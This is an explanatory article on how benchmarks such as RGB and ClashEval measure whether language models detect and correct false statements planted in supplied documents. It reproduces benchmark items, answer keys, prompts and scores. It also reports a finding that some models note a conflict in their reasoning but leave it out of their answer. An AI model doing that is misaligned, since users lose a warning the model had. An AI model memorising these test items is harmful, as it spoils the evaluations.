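# Error detection and correction rates: measuring whether language models notice and fix false statements in their context

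## Detecting and correcting errors in supplied text: the basic measures

The error detection rate and the error correction rate measure how often a language model notices and fixes false statements in the text it is given. The detection rate is the share of documents containing an error for which the model reports an error. The correction rate is the share of errors for which the model gives the right fact. Researchers compute both rates for search results, clinical notes, newspaper articles and scientific papers, but their methods vary.

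Suppose a user asks a model who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature and supplies a news article to answer from. Someone has altered the article, replacing the name of the actual winner, Abdulrazak Gurnah, with another. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) built test cases of this kind in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and introduced the terms "error detection rate" and "error correction rate".

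When an article gives a false name instead of Gurnah, the model can repeat the false name or refuse to answer. It can also answer "Gurnah" without mentioning the error, which gives the user no reason to doubt the article. Or it can report that the article contains a factual error, with or without naming Gurnah. Only a report counts as detection, so silently giving the right answer and repeating the false name both score zero on that measure.

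Some responses give both the supplied text's claim and the model's own answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) asked which award John Steinbeck received and supplied a context that named the Alabama Hall of Fame. An ordinary system answered "Alabama Hall of Fame". Their system attributed that answer to the supplied information and added that, as far as it knew, Steinbeck received the Nobel Prize in Literature.

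### Context, prior knowledge and conflict

The doctored article is part of the model's *context*, the text that reaches a model along with a request, such as a retrieved document, a note, or something the user asserts. The model's *prior knowledge* is what it learned in training and can state without the document. Papers usually call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Testers check whether a model knows a particular fact by asking about it with no document attached and recording the *closed-book answer*.

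Much of the context given to models comes from a search system. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software fetches documents that look relevant to a question and passes them to the model to help it answer. The method treats these documents as more reliable than the model's training data, which go out of date and have gaps, but sometimes the documents are less reliable. Pham Van and Tran recount that in May 2024 a search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce, repeating a joke from a forum thread.

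A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between the context and the model's prior knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of how models recall facts, also uses the term for contradictions between two retrieved documents and for inconsistencies within the model's own knowledge that appear when someone rewords a question.

When a model disagrees with a document, the model may be the one that is wrong. Pham Van and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE that keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it, which come from the Wikidata knowledge base. In closed-book answering, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of their two models, answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly, so reporting an error at every disagreement would be a poor policy for that model.

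The size of the disagreement between a model and the supplied text is also not enough to tell which is right. With their other model, Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers measured how far the supplied facts shifted the model's predictions for the start of its answer. The shift was larger when the facts were wrong, by 0.069 on average. But among wrong contexts, the average shift was about the same whether the closed-book answer was right (0.375) or not (0.367).

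### Four points of failure

A model can fail to correct a false statement in a document in four ways. It may not know the fact, it may know the fact but not notice that the document contradicts it, it may notice the contradiction but not mention it, or it may report the error but offer a wrong correction.

A closed-book question checks whether a model knows a fact. Without one, a tester can't tell whether the model missed an error because it lacked the knowledge or because it didn't pay attention. A model can know a fact and still mostly fail to use it when simply asked for an answer. Pham Van and Tran looked at questions their models had answered correctly closed-book. Given a wrong context and permission to use its own knowledge, Qwen still gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time, and Llama 12.0%. When the models first wrote notes confirming or contradicting each supplied fact, the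 figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%.

Those figures cannot show whether the models missed the conflict or noticed it but didn't mention it. Other work suggests that models often notice without mentioning. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting* (a different Chen and Lin from those of the Nobel case), found that some models correct a false claim when it is presented alone but not when it appears within a routine task. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found that some models note a conflict in their reasoning, the text they write before answering, but omit it from the answer.

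The last failure occurs because spotting an error and repairing it are different abilities. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions. They then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second attempt. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, but only about a third of the changes produced a right one. That share was much the same whether or not the model had just judged its first answer wrong. The researchers compare this to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory. A person may be unable to recall a name but still recognize that a suggested name is wrong. The experiment tested a model on its own answers, so it is indirect evidence about errors in supplied documents.

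A reader can detect some errors without knowing the facts involved. If an article gives the prize to one writer in its first paragraph and to another in its last, a reader who has heard of neither can report a problem. *HAD* (2025), a classification of errors in generated text, has a separate category for errors that the input alone refutes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) is about testing how well people work with AI assistants. In its simulations, the assistant noticed two conflicting figures in its materials in all 10 runs.

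Implausibility is another clue that a statement is false. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones of varying plausibility, the model rejected the far-fetched answers more reliably than the plausible ones. But neither clue is enough to correct the error. A contradiction between two names shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

### The rates and their denominators

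To compute the rates, testers need documents with a *planted error*, a false statement they have put into a correct text. They should also have *clean documents*, matching texts without a planted error. In an invented test with 100 of each, the model reports an error in 60 of the documents with a planted error, and in 48 of those 60 it also gives the right fact. It also reports an error in 20 of the clean documents.

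| | Model reports an error | Model reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 60 (48 with the right fact) | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The error detection rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Other fields call this recall, the hit rate or the true positive rate. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of clean documents that the model reports as wrong, here 20%. *Precision* is the share of the model's reports that are right, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Precision depends on *prevalence*, the share of checked items that contain an error. This test sets prevalence at one half, and the same model's precision is lower where errors are rarer.

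The error correction rate comes in two forms:

- over detected errors: 48 ÷ 60 = 80%
- over all errors: 48 ÷ 100 = 48%

The 2023 benchmark requests a correction after the model has identified an error, so it uses the first form, which measures how often the model repairs the errors it detects. The second form measures how often, across all errors, the user gets both a warning and the right fact. The two can differ widely. A model that detected 5 errors in 100 and repaired 4 of them would also score 80% on the first form, but 4% on the second. The second form equals the detection rate multiplied by the first form (0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48), so any two of the three figures are enough to calculate the third.

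That arithmetic holds only if a correction has to come with a report. Suppose that in 10 of the 40 documents where the model reported nothing, it still gave the right name. A grader who looks only for the right name would count 58 corrections. The example also generously assumes that all 60 reports identify the planted error and not a correct sentence nearby. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models were good at recognising a conflict but much weaker at pinpointing the conflicting passage.

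The figures that Pham Van and Tran report for their own system allow the same calculation on real output. Running on Qwen, the system flagged a conflict in 76.9% of wrong contexts and 12.7% of clean ones, and it named the right answer in 63.6% of the wrong contexts it flagged. It therefore both flagged the conflict and named the right answer in about 49% of all wrong contexts. With Llama, the three reported figures were 45.6%, 14.2% and 43.8%, which gives about 20%. The right answer appeared somewhere in Llama's output for 42.7% of all wrong contexts, so roughly half of these right answers were silent, with no flag, even though the system was built to compare the two sources. The ordinary system they tested it against returned only a short answer and flagged nothing.

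### Sensitivity and the readiness to report

A model that reports an error in every document has a detection rate of 100%. Its false alarm rate is also 100%, and its precision in the invented test is 50%, the same as the prevalence. A test without clean documents cannot distinguish this model from a perfect checker. Peh and colleagues write that scoring only hits "rewards suspicion". *GeoContext* (2026), which measures how often models that read images confirm false claims about a location, points out that a model answering "no" to everything gets every false claim right. A model that never reports an error can look just as good on the clean documents.

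Signal detection theory separately measures how well a model distinguishes documents with errors from clean ones and how readily it reports errors. It assumes that each document gives the model some amount of evidence of an error. Documents with errors give more evidence on average than clean ones, but the two groups overlap. The model reports an error whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

Write H for the detection rate and FA for the false alarm rate. Let z(p) be the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The usual formulas, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models, are:

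d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The *sensitivity* d' is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. When d' is zero, the model reports errors just as often in clean documents as in faulty ones. The *criterion* c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the groups. A positive c means the model is biased against reporting errors, and a negative c means it is biased toward reporting them.

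For the invented test, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.20) is −0.842, so d' is about 1.09 and c is about 0.29. The average faulty document therefore gives about one standard deviation more evidence of an error than the average clean one, and the two distributions overlap considerably. The positive c means the model is slightly biased against reporting errors. If its threshold were midway between the two averages, it would detect about 71% of the errors and raise false alarms on 29% of the clean documents.

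For the model that always reports, both rates are 1 and z is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard remedy, which adds one half to each count and one to each total. Both rates then become 100.5 ÷ 101, d' is 0, and c is about −2.58.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Model that always reports | 100% | 100% | 0 | −2.58 |
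| Qwen system, Pham Van and Tran | 76.9% | 12.7% | 1.88 | 0.20 |
| Llama system, Pham Van and Tran | 45.6% | 14.2% | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Gemma on its own answers, Kumaran and colleagues | 32% | 2% | 1.67 | 1.34 |

Gemma's row shows why the detection rate alone misleads. The model endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught only 32% of its errors, about half the invented model's share. Yet its d' is clearly higher. If it reported freely enough to raise false alarms on 20% of right answers, it would catch about 80% of the wrong ones. Its weakness is mostly reluctance, and a lower threshold might fix much of that, whereas no threshold would do the same for Llama. (Kumaran and colleagues count accepting a right answer as the hit, so their c has the opposite sign.)

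The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, so neither a positive nor a negative c is a fault in itself. With equal numbers of faulty and clean documents, the best c is 0 if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and the invented model's 0.29 if a false alarm is about 1.4 times as harmful as a missed error. A hospital checking drug doses would presumably want a lower c.

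Comparing c across tests is risky. Dong and colleagues warn that with simple right-or-wrong labels, its value depends on each benchmark's mix of examples. It also reflects habits unrelated to caution. They asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "no" meant going ahead. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "no". A checker with that habit could seem reluctant to flag errors when asked "Does this document contain an error?" and too ready to flag them when asked "Is this document correct?"

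## RGB: the benchmark that defined the two rates

Chen and colleagues defined the error detection and correction rates for one part of the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB). That part supplies documents with planted errors and has 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese. The other three parts test whether a model can find the answer among irrelevant documents, refuse when no document contains it, and combine facts from several documents. The first models tested, in 2023, detected fewer than one in ten of the planted errors. In a 2026 rerun, detection rates ranged from 4% to 100%, and much of that range came from changes to the prompt and to the software around the model.

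### How the researchers made the documents

Chen and colleagues drew the questions for the other three parts from recent news, so that models could not answer them from training alone. The error test needs questions that a model can answer from training, because otherwise it could not correct the errors. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT (then gpt-3.5-turbo) generate questions it could already answer. Given a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, it produced the question about the 2021 literature prize, along with the answer "Abdulrazak Gurnah".

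The researchers checked these answers by hand and used Google to collect documents for each question. They cut the web pages into passages of at most 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and used a ranking program to pick the 30 that best matched the question. Then they changed the answer and edited the passages to match. In one of their examples, the question is which city hosted the 2004 Olympic Games, and the answer in the passages is New York.

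This method changes only the answer in each passage, so other details may still fit the truth. A passage that names someone else as the winner of Gurnah's prize could still mention Zanzibar, where Gurnah was born. Apart from such details, the model has little except prior knowledge to help it detect the error. It receives five documents per question, and by default the benchmark's code takes all five from the falsified set. They all give the same false answer, so the model can't detect the error by comparing them.

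Every question in all four parts comes with the same instruction. It warns that the documents may contain "noisy or factually incorrect information" and sets three rules:

- If the documents contain the correct answer, give it.
- If they do not contain the answer, reply with a fixed sentence about insufficient information.
- If some of the documents are inconsistent with the facts, reply "There are factual errors in the provided documents." and give the correct answer.

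The second and third rules overlap. If all five documents name the wrong laureate, none of them contains the right answer, so a model could reasonably follow the second rule and refuse. The benchmark would count that refusal as a missed error.

RGB's detection rate applies to a model that has been warned to expect errors, and Chen and colleagues state that they test no other situation. *RAGStress* (2026), a newer benchmark for search-based answering, uses a neutral prompt that does not ask the model to flag inconsistencies or distrust the documents, because it is meant to test what models do by default. It scores whether the answer is right but does not measure whether the model reported a problem.

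### The five scores

Chen and colleagues report five figures for the error test:

- **Acc** is closed-book accuracy.
- **Acc_doc** is the share of questions the model answers correctly when it has the falsified documents.
- **ED** is the error detection rate by exact matching. A response counts if it contains the prescribed wording.
- **ED*** is the error detection rate with ChatGPT as the grader, which also accepts reports in other words.
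- **CR** is the error correction rate, the share of detected errors for which the response contains the right answer.

The benchmark's code applies the first of the two detection measures more loosely than its description suggests. It searches for the phrase "factual errors", or a Chinese equivalent, rather than the whole sentence, so a response stating that the documents contain *no* factual errors would count as a detection. The search for the right answer ignores capitalization and accepts the answer anywhere in the response, so a response that offers both the false name and the true one passes.

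The ChatGPT grader receives only the response, without the question or the documents. One worked example in its instructions is a response saying that J. K. Rowling wrote Harry Potter. The instructions label this response a failure to identify an error because it does not mention the document. Neither method checks which statement the response identifies as false, so flagging a correct sentence earns the same credit as flagging the planted error.

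### The 2023 results

Chen and colleagues tested six models, but the results include only two, one of them in both languages. All figures are percentages.

| Model and language | Acc | Acc_doc | ED | ED* | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 57.14 |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 33.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 25.00 |

ChatGPT answered 89 of the 100 English questions correctly without documents. With the falsified documents, it answered 9 correctly despite the warning, and it reported an error in 7 or 8, depending on the grader.

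The two graders, exact matching and ChatGPT, nearly agree on the error test because the models reported so few errors in any wording. They differ widely on RGB's refusal test, where exact matching counted ChatGPT as refusing 5.33% of the Chinese questions and the ChatGPT grader counted 43.33%. Most of those refusals didn't use the prescribed wording, so exact matching missed them. A similar gap could have appeared in the error test if the models had reported many errors.

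Whether a low detection rate is a fault depends on what one expects of retrieval-augmented generation. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody designed it to correct its own documents, since its purpose is to supply knowledge the model lacks. They still consider the problem crucial in practice because the internet contains so much false news. Trusting the documents does as much harm as possible in RGB, since every set of documents is false and the model usually knows the correct answer. The same habit would cause far fewer errors with a search system that is mostly right. But the instruction told the models to report factual errors, so models that trusted the documents also failed to follow it.

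### Four corrections out of seven

The correction rate of 57.14% rests on very few cases. With 100 questions, a detection rate (ED*) of 7% means 7 detected errors, of which 4 were corrected. The Chinese correction rates are 1 of 3 for ChatGPT and 1 of 4 for Qwen.

The fractions also show which detections the researchers counted. Exact matching found 8 detections in ChatGPT's English responses and 5 in Qwen's, but no whole number of corrections out of 8 gives 57.14%, and none out of 5 gives 25%. The denominators must be the 7, 3 and 4 detections that the ChatGPT grader found. The benchmark's scoring code also takes the responses that the grader marked as reporting an error and calculates the share that contain the right answer.

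A correction rate based on 7 cases is very imprecise. If one of ChatGPT's four corrected English responses had contained a wrong name, its rate would have been 43% instead of 57%. The Wilson interval, a standard margin of error that works for small counts, gives a 95% range of about 25% to 84% for 4 of 7. The range is 6% to 79% for ChatGPT's 1 of 3 in Chinese, and 5% to 70% for Qwen's 1 of 4. We therefore can't conclude from the table that ChatGPT was better at correcting errors in English than in Chinese, or better than Qwen.

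Dividing by all errors gives a steadier and much lower figure. ChatGPT reported the error and supplied the right fact in 4 of 100 English cases, with a 95% range of about 2% to 10%. In Chinese, each model did so in 1 of 100 cases.

The 57% correction rate also shouldn't be read as a general ability to correct errors, because the 7 errors ChatGPT detected are not a random sample of the 100. They may well be the ones that contradicted the facts it knew best, and those are the easiest to correct. A prompt that pushed the model to report more errors would add harder cases, so the correction rate could fall even as the total number of corrections rose.

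Unlike the two rates, the accuracy scores count right answers given without a report of an error. ChatGPT gave the right answer to 9 English questions with falsified documents, but only 4 right answers came with such a report. If both figures describe the same responses, the other 5 were silent corrections. In Chinese, 16 of ChatGPT's 17 right answers and 11 of Qwen's 12 were also silent, bringing the total across the three rows to 32 of 38. The models resisted the false documents more often than the detection rate suggests, but they usually did so without giving the user a reason to distrust the documents.

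### Which facts the models knew

A missed error is informative only if the model knew the fact. Chen and colleagues asked their models the questions without giving them any documents and found that most of them struggled, so they kept only those with an accuracy above 70%. With six models and two languages, this left three of twelve possible combinations.

This rule excludes whole models, but it doesn't remove the questions that the remaining models get wrong. ChatGPT's score includes 11 English questions it got wrong closed-book, and Qwen's includes 23 questions it could not answer. These questions limit how many errors each model can correct, and the limit differs between models. A model with 77% closed-book accuracy can use its own knowledge to correct at most about 77 errors in 100, while a model with 100% accuracy could in principle correct them all.

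Missing knowledge explains almost none of the failure in the 2023 results, however. Even if all 7 of ChatGPT's English detections were among the 89 questions it had answered correctly, its detection rate on facts it knew would be 7 of 89, or 7.9%. The same assumption gives 3.3% for ChatGPT in Chinese and 5.2% for Qwen. Missing knowledge would matter more in comparing models whose detection rates were high enough to be limited by it, and some later tests check whether the model knows each fact.

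ChatGPT failed some of these questions even though they came from its own list of things it knew. One possible reason is that exact matching rejects a correct answer if its spelling is unexpected. Another is that models vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so asking a closed-book question once gives a noisy measure of what a model knows.

The questions use facts that ChatGPT supplied in 2023, and these tend to be famous, such as Nobel laureates and Olympic host cities. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well models handle errors in obscure facts, where they have less knowledge to check the document against.

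### The missing clean documents

Every question in RGB's error test comes with planted errors, so nobody can compute a false alarm rate from the published results, and the low scores could mean two things. ChatGPT, for example, detected 7% of the English errors. If it would also have reported errors in 1% of clean document sets, its sensitivity d' would be about 0.85, meaning it could tell clean documents from ones with errors to some extent but was extremely reluctant to report anything. If it would have reported errors in 7% of the clean sets, d' would be zero, meaning it couldn't tell them apart at all.

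Adding the control would take little work. According to *Data Loader for RGB Dataset*, a program file that other developers wrote for running the benchmark, the English data for each question contain the true answer, the false answer, irrelevant passages, the falsified passages and their unaltered originals. A tester could ask the same 100 questions with the originals and count how often models report an error. Searching the responses for the false answer would also distinguish models that repeated the error from models that refused. Chen and colleagues write that models often trusted the false information, but their table does not separate these two outcomes.

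Two detection rates reported "on RGB" can come from different mixes of passages. The loader in the same file gives the model three falsified passages and two irrelevant ones, while the original code gives five falsified ones by default.

*RAGStress* has the kind of comparison that RGB lacks, though for accuracy rather than reports of error. It tested five models on 700 multiple-choice exam questions, with five retrieved passages per question, and recorded each model's accuracy with clean passages, with no passages, and with four types of corruption at three levels of severity. Accuracy with clean passages ranged from 42.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 86.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, so a score of 40% under corruption would be a drop of about 2 percentage points for Llama and 47 for Claude. The larger sample also makes the scores more precise. A score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage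 points with 700 questions and about 10 with RGB's 100.

### Newer open models

Later models do much better on RGB's falsified documents. *RAG System Evaluation on RGB Dataset*, an informal, undated web tool for comparing models on the benchmark, gives results for five open models released after ChatGPT's 2023 run. Its figures are all consistent with a set of 50 questions. Closed-book accuracy was 94% to 100%, so these models knew nearly all of the facts.

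The correction rates are again shares of detected errors, and we can use the underlying counts to separate reported corrections from silent ones.

| Model | Acc_doc | Detection rate | Correction rate | Reported and corrected, of all 50 | Right answer, no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 34% | 29% (5 of 17) | 10% | 4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12% | 24% | 33% (4 of 12) | 8% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 34% | 53% (9 of 17) | 18% | 4% |
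| Qwen 2.5 32B | 44% | 68% | 62% (21 of 34) | 42% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distill Llama 70B | 72% | 50% | 84% (21 of 25) | 42% | 30% |

The ranking of the models in the last two rows depends on the measure. DeepSeek's model gave the right answer far more often and had the higher correction rate, but Qwen detected more errors. Each model gave the user both a warning and the right fact in 21 of 50 cases. DeepSeek's model stands out because it gave another 15 right answers without reporting an error.

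Some of those 15 may be an artifact of the scoring. DeepSeek's model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a search for the right name would also find it in the reasoning, unless the testers removed that text first. The reasoning could have mentioned "Gurnah" before the model gave the false name, and the response would still have passed. The page also has a labeling problem, because a second table lists DeepSeek's model with exactly the figures that the first gives for Llama 3 8B. Given these problems and a test of only 50 questions, the figures show a large improvement since 2023 but are too rough to establish which of these models is best.

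### The 2026 rerun

The fullest published rerun is in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on RGB's English error test in the benchmark's standard setup. The model reported an error for 77% of the questions, its correction rate was 100%, and its Acc_doc was 71%.

They list GPT-3.5 beside it with an ED* of 7, a CR of 57.14 and an Acc_doc of 9. These figures are identical to ChatGPT's in the 2023 table, as are the GPT-3.5 scores for combining facts from several documents (55, 51 and 34). Only the closed-book accuracy differs, at 93% instead of 89%. Most of this row therefore looks copied from the old results rather than produced by a new run.

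The jump from 7% to 77% is too large for differences in knowledge to explain, since closed-book accuracy rose only from 89% or 93% to 96%. GPT-4o-mini must have been better at using what it knew, more willing to report errors, or better at following the instruction. The data had also been public since 2023, so the model may have seen some of the questions in training. Because the test included no clean documents, we can't tell how much of the gain came from being more willing to report errors. GPT-4o-mini's d' would be about 2.0, a strong result, if it raised false alarms on 10% of clean document sets, but about 0.5 if it raised them on 60%.

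Amamou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether *GraphRAG* could improve the results. GraphRAG turns documents into a network of facts. A language model extracts the entities in the passages (people, places, organizations), the relationships between them, and short descriptions of both. The method then groups closely related entities and summarizes each group, and the answering model works from this material. In the rerun, GPT-4o-mini built a separate network for each question from the passages that RGB supplies, and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-3.5 answered.

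The team combined the network with four prompts: RGB's own instruction, GraphRAG's default prompt, and two they wrote themselves. In one of their own prompts, they told the model to use only the supplied material, and in the other they let it add its own knowledge. The table gives the results as percentages. The last column multiplies ED* by CR, which should equal the share of all errors that the model both reported and corrected.

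| Answering model and setup | Acc_doc | ED* | CR | ED* × CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard RGB | 9 | 7 | 57.14 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5, network, RGB prompt | 1 | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5, network, default prompt | 7 | 60.60 | 95 | 58 |
| GPT-3.5, network, supplied material only | 3 | 15.15 | 13.33 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, network, own knowledge allowed | 24.24 | 94.94 | 95.74 | 91 |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard RGB | 71 | 77 | 100 | 77 |
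| GPT-4o-mini, network, RGB prompt | 11.11 | 16.16 | 81.25 | 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini, network, default prompt | 8 | 62.26 | 98.38 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini, network, supplied material only | 0 | 62.62 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, network, own knowledge allowed | 35.35 | 100 | 85.85 | 86 |

GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 77% to 16% when it received the network instead of the original passages, with the same instruction. Amamou and colleagues do not isolate the cause. The conversion may remove leftover details that reveal that a passage was falsified, or it may make a sentence from a news story look like an established fact. Changing the prompt while keeping the network fixed raised the detection rate from 16% to 100%, although the model and its knowledge stayed the same.

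Instructions can directly affect the correction rate. When the prompt restricted GPT-4o-mini to the supplied documents, it reported errors in 62 of 99 cases and corrected none. That restriction left it no permitted source for the right facts, so it may have made no corrections because it followed the instruction rather than because it was unable to correct the errors.

The prompt that produced the 100% score may have made GPT-4o-mini better at detecting errors, or it may have made the model more likely to flag any passage, accurate or not. Only a run with the unaltered passages could distinguish between the two.

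Comparing correction rates across the setups can also mislead. Amamou and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini had its best correction rate, 100%, in the standard setup, compared with 85.85% when it used the network and its own knowledge. But it corrected a smaller share of all errors in the standard setup, 77% compared with 86%. With the network and its own knowledge, the model detected more errors but failed to correct some of the additional ones.

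### Figures that do not fit together

That 86% is in doubt. Most of the figures for the network setups fit a set of 99 questions, one fewer than the full English set. In the row with an ED* of 100, the model detected all 99 errors. The CR of 85.85% means that 85 of those 99 responses contained the right answer, but the Acc_doc of 35.35% means that only 35 did. These scores cannot all be correct if they describe the same responses and a right answer means the same thing in each, because the corrected responses are a subset of the right ones.

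The problem affects six of the ten rows, in which the product of ED* and CR is larger than Acc_doc. The gap is widest for GPT-3.5 with the network and its own knowledge, which apparently corrected 90 of 99 errors but gave 24 right answers. Even the standard setup has 77 corrections and 71 right answers. The product does not exceed Acc_doc in the 2023 table or for any of the five models in the informal web comparison. Amamou and colleagues note the default prompt's low Acc_doc, but they treat it as a drawback of that setup and not as a conflict between the measures.

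Several explanations are possible. The team may have collected the scores in separate runs, for example by asking for a plain answer in one and a check of the documents in the other. Or they may have graded Acc_doc more strictly. A strict grader might reject "the documents name another writer, but the prize went to Gurnah" as an answer because it contains the false claim as well as the true one, but accept it as a correction.

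A quirk in the benchmark's code could also produce the pattern. When a response contains the phrase "insufficient information", the code labels it a refusal and does not search it for the right answer. The script for exact matching counts a response as corrected if it reports factual errors and did not fail that search. A refusal that reports errors therefore counts as corrected, although it does not count as right. If 50 of the 99 responses had reported errors and then declined to answer, the script would return exactly the figures in the disputed row. GPT-4o-mini's correction rate of zero in the "supplied material only" setup is evidence against this explanation, because the published prompt for that setup prescribes a refusal with the same phrase. But the team adapted its prompts to each part of RGB, so the published version may not be the one it used for the error test.

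Copying errors may have played some part. GPT-4o-mini's ED* with the default prompt is listed as 62.26, which doesn't match any whole number of responses out of 99 or 100. Swapping the last two digits gives 62.62, which would match 62 of 99, and the CR beside it matches 61 of 62. Such a swap would explain that figure, but not a gap of 50 responses.

The explanation matters to someone choosing between these systems. If the low Acc_doc comes from a separate run or a strict grader, GPT-4o-mini with the network and its own knowledge warned users and gave the right fact for about 86% of errors. If the extra "corrections" were refusals, it did both for at most 35% of errors. That is less than half the rate for its standard setup, even if all 6 of that setup's extra corrections were also refusals.

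## ClashEval and FaithEval: prior knowledge and the choice of the right answer

RGB's error test gives a model only false documents, and its knowledge check excludes whole models but not individual questions. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) first asks each model every question without a document, then compares that answer with the one the model gives after reading a document. It also includes cases where the document is right and the model's own answer is wrong, because a model that ignores all documents would score very well if tested only on false ones.

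ClashEval scores the answer a model gives. It doesn't record whether the model reports an error, so it has no detection rate, but it does show when a model abandons a correct answer it would otherwise give. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built a test that marks a model correct when it follows a false passage over its prior knowledge, so the same answer can be right on that test and wrong on ClashEval.

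### How ClashEval compares the two answers

Wu and colleagues report a total of 1,294 questions, although the counts for the six domains add up to 1,278. The questions cover drug doses, Olympic records, news stories from March 2024, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the questions from source pages and extracted the right answers.

The researchers then altered the answer in each document by varying amounts. They multiplied doses, sports records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names and places at three levels, using a similar real name, an invented one or a joke. Miami, for instance, became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

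The three measures use the cases in which either the document or the closed-book answer is right:

- **Accuracy** is the share of these cases in which the model's final answer is right.
- **Prior bias** is how often the model keeps a wrong closed-book answer although the document is right.
- **Context bias** is how often the model adopts a false answer from the document although its closed-book answer was right.

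One published example is a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer is 30 mg. GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer | Which source was right? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg | neither |
| 12 mg | 20 mg | neither |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg | the document |
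| 45 mg | 45 mg | neither |
| 300 mg | 20 mg | neither |

GPT-4o rejected three of the four false doses, including the tenfold overdose, and it replaced its own wrong answer with the document's when the document was right. But it never corrected a false dose, because its own answer was also wrong. ClashEval's measures include only the 30 mg row, which counts toward accuracy. They exclude the other four rows because neither the document nor GPT-4o's own answer was right. Counting every rejected falsehood as a success would give GPT-4o three successes, even though it answered with a wrong dose each time.

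Another example shows both context bias and a fault in the answer key. The question asks for the men's Olympic speed skating record for 10,000 metres. The key and GPT-4o's closed-book answer are both 49.45, which the altered versions treat as seconds. To finish in that time, a skater would need to average more than 700 km/h. GPT-4o kept this answer when the document gave a tenth of it, but switched to the document's figure when that was 0.4, 1.5 or 10 times the value. The benchmark scores all three switches as errors. Real record times are above 12 minutes, so the tenfold figure of 8:10 is closer to the truth than the key.

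### Confidence and the size of the error

For the three models with available token probabilities (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3), Wu and colleagues averaged the token probabilities of each closed-book answer. They sorted the answers into ten bands by this average and measured how often the model followed the document in each band. In all six domains, models followed the document less often when their closed-book answer was more probable.

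The slopes of the fitted lines ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. As the probability of the closed-book answer rises from 0 to 100%, the chance of following the document falls by 10 percentage points at the shallowest slope and 45 at the steepest. Higher confidence therefore reduced reliance on the document substantially in some domains and very little in others.

Confidence is also a poor guide to whether the model is right. Llama-3's closed-book answers had an average probability of 73%, but only 23% of them were correct. GPT-4o's answers had an average probability of 68%, and 47% were correct. Trusting Llama-3 whenever it is confident would preserve many of its mistakes.

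Comparing two probabilities works better than looking at one. Wu and colleagues ranked the probability of the closed-book answer among other closed-book answers, and that of the answer given with the document among other answers of that kind, then chose the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Its reported context bias fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while its prior bias rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The method overrode more documents, including some correct ones, but on this benchmark it corrected more errors than it introduced. Substituting closed-book answers at random until the prior bias reached the same level gave an accuracy of only 57.5%.

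The models also followed an altered value less often the further it was from the truth. This is an average over many questions, and the olanzapine answers fit it only loosely, since GPT-4o accepted 45 mg but rejected 12 mg. For alterations of the same size, Claude Opus followed the false document about 30% less often than GPT-4o.

An absurd error in a document can even help a model reach a correct answer that it doesn't give without the document. Ivan Rybovalov was born in Simferopol, but GPT-4o answered Kharkiv when it had no document. It repeated the error when given a document that listed his birthplace as Sevastopol, but answered Simferopol when the document listed "Simpsonsopolis". It may have inferred the right city from the distorted name or from the rest of the document.

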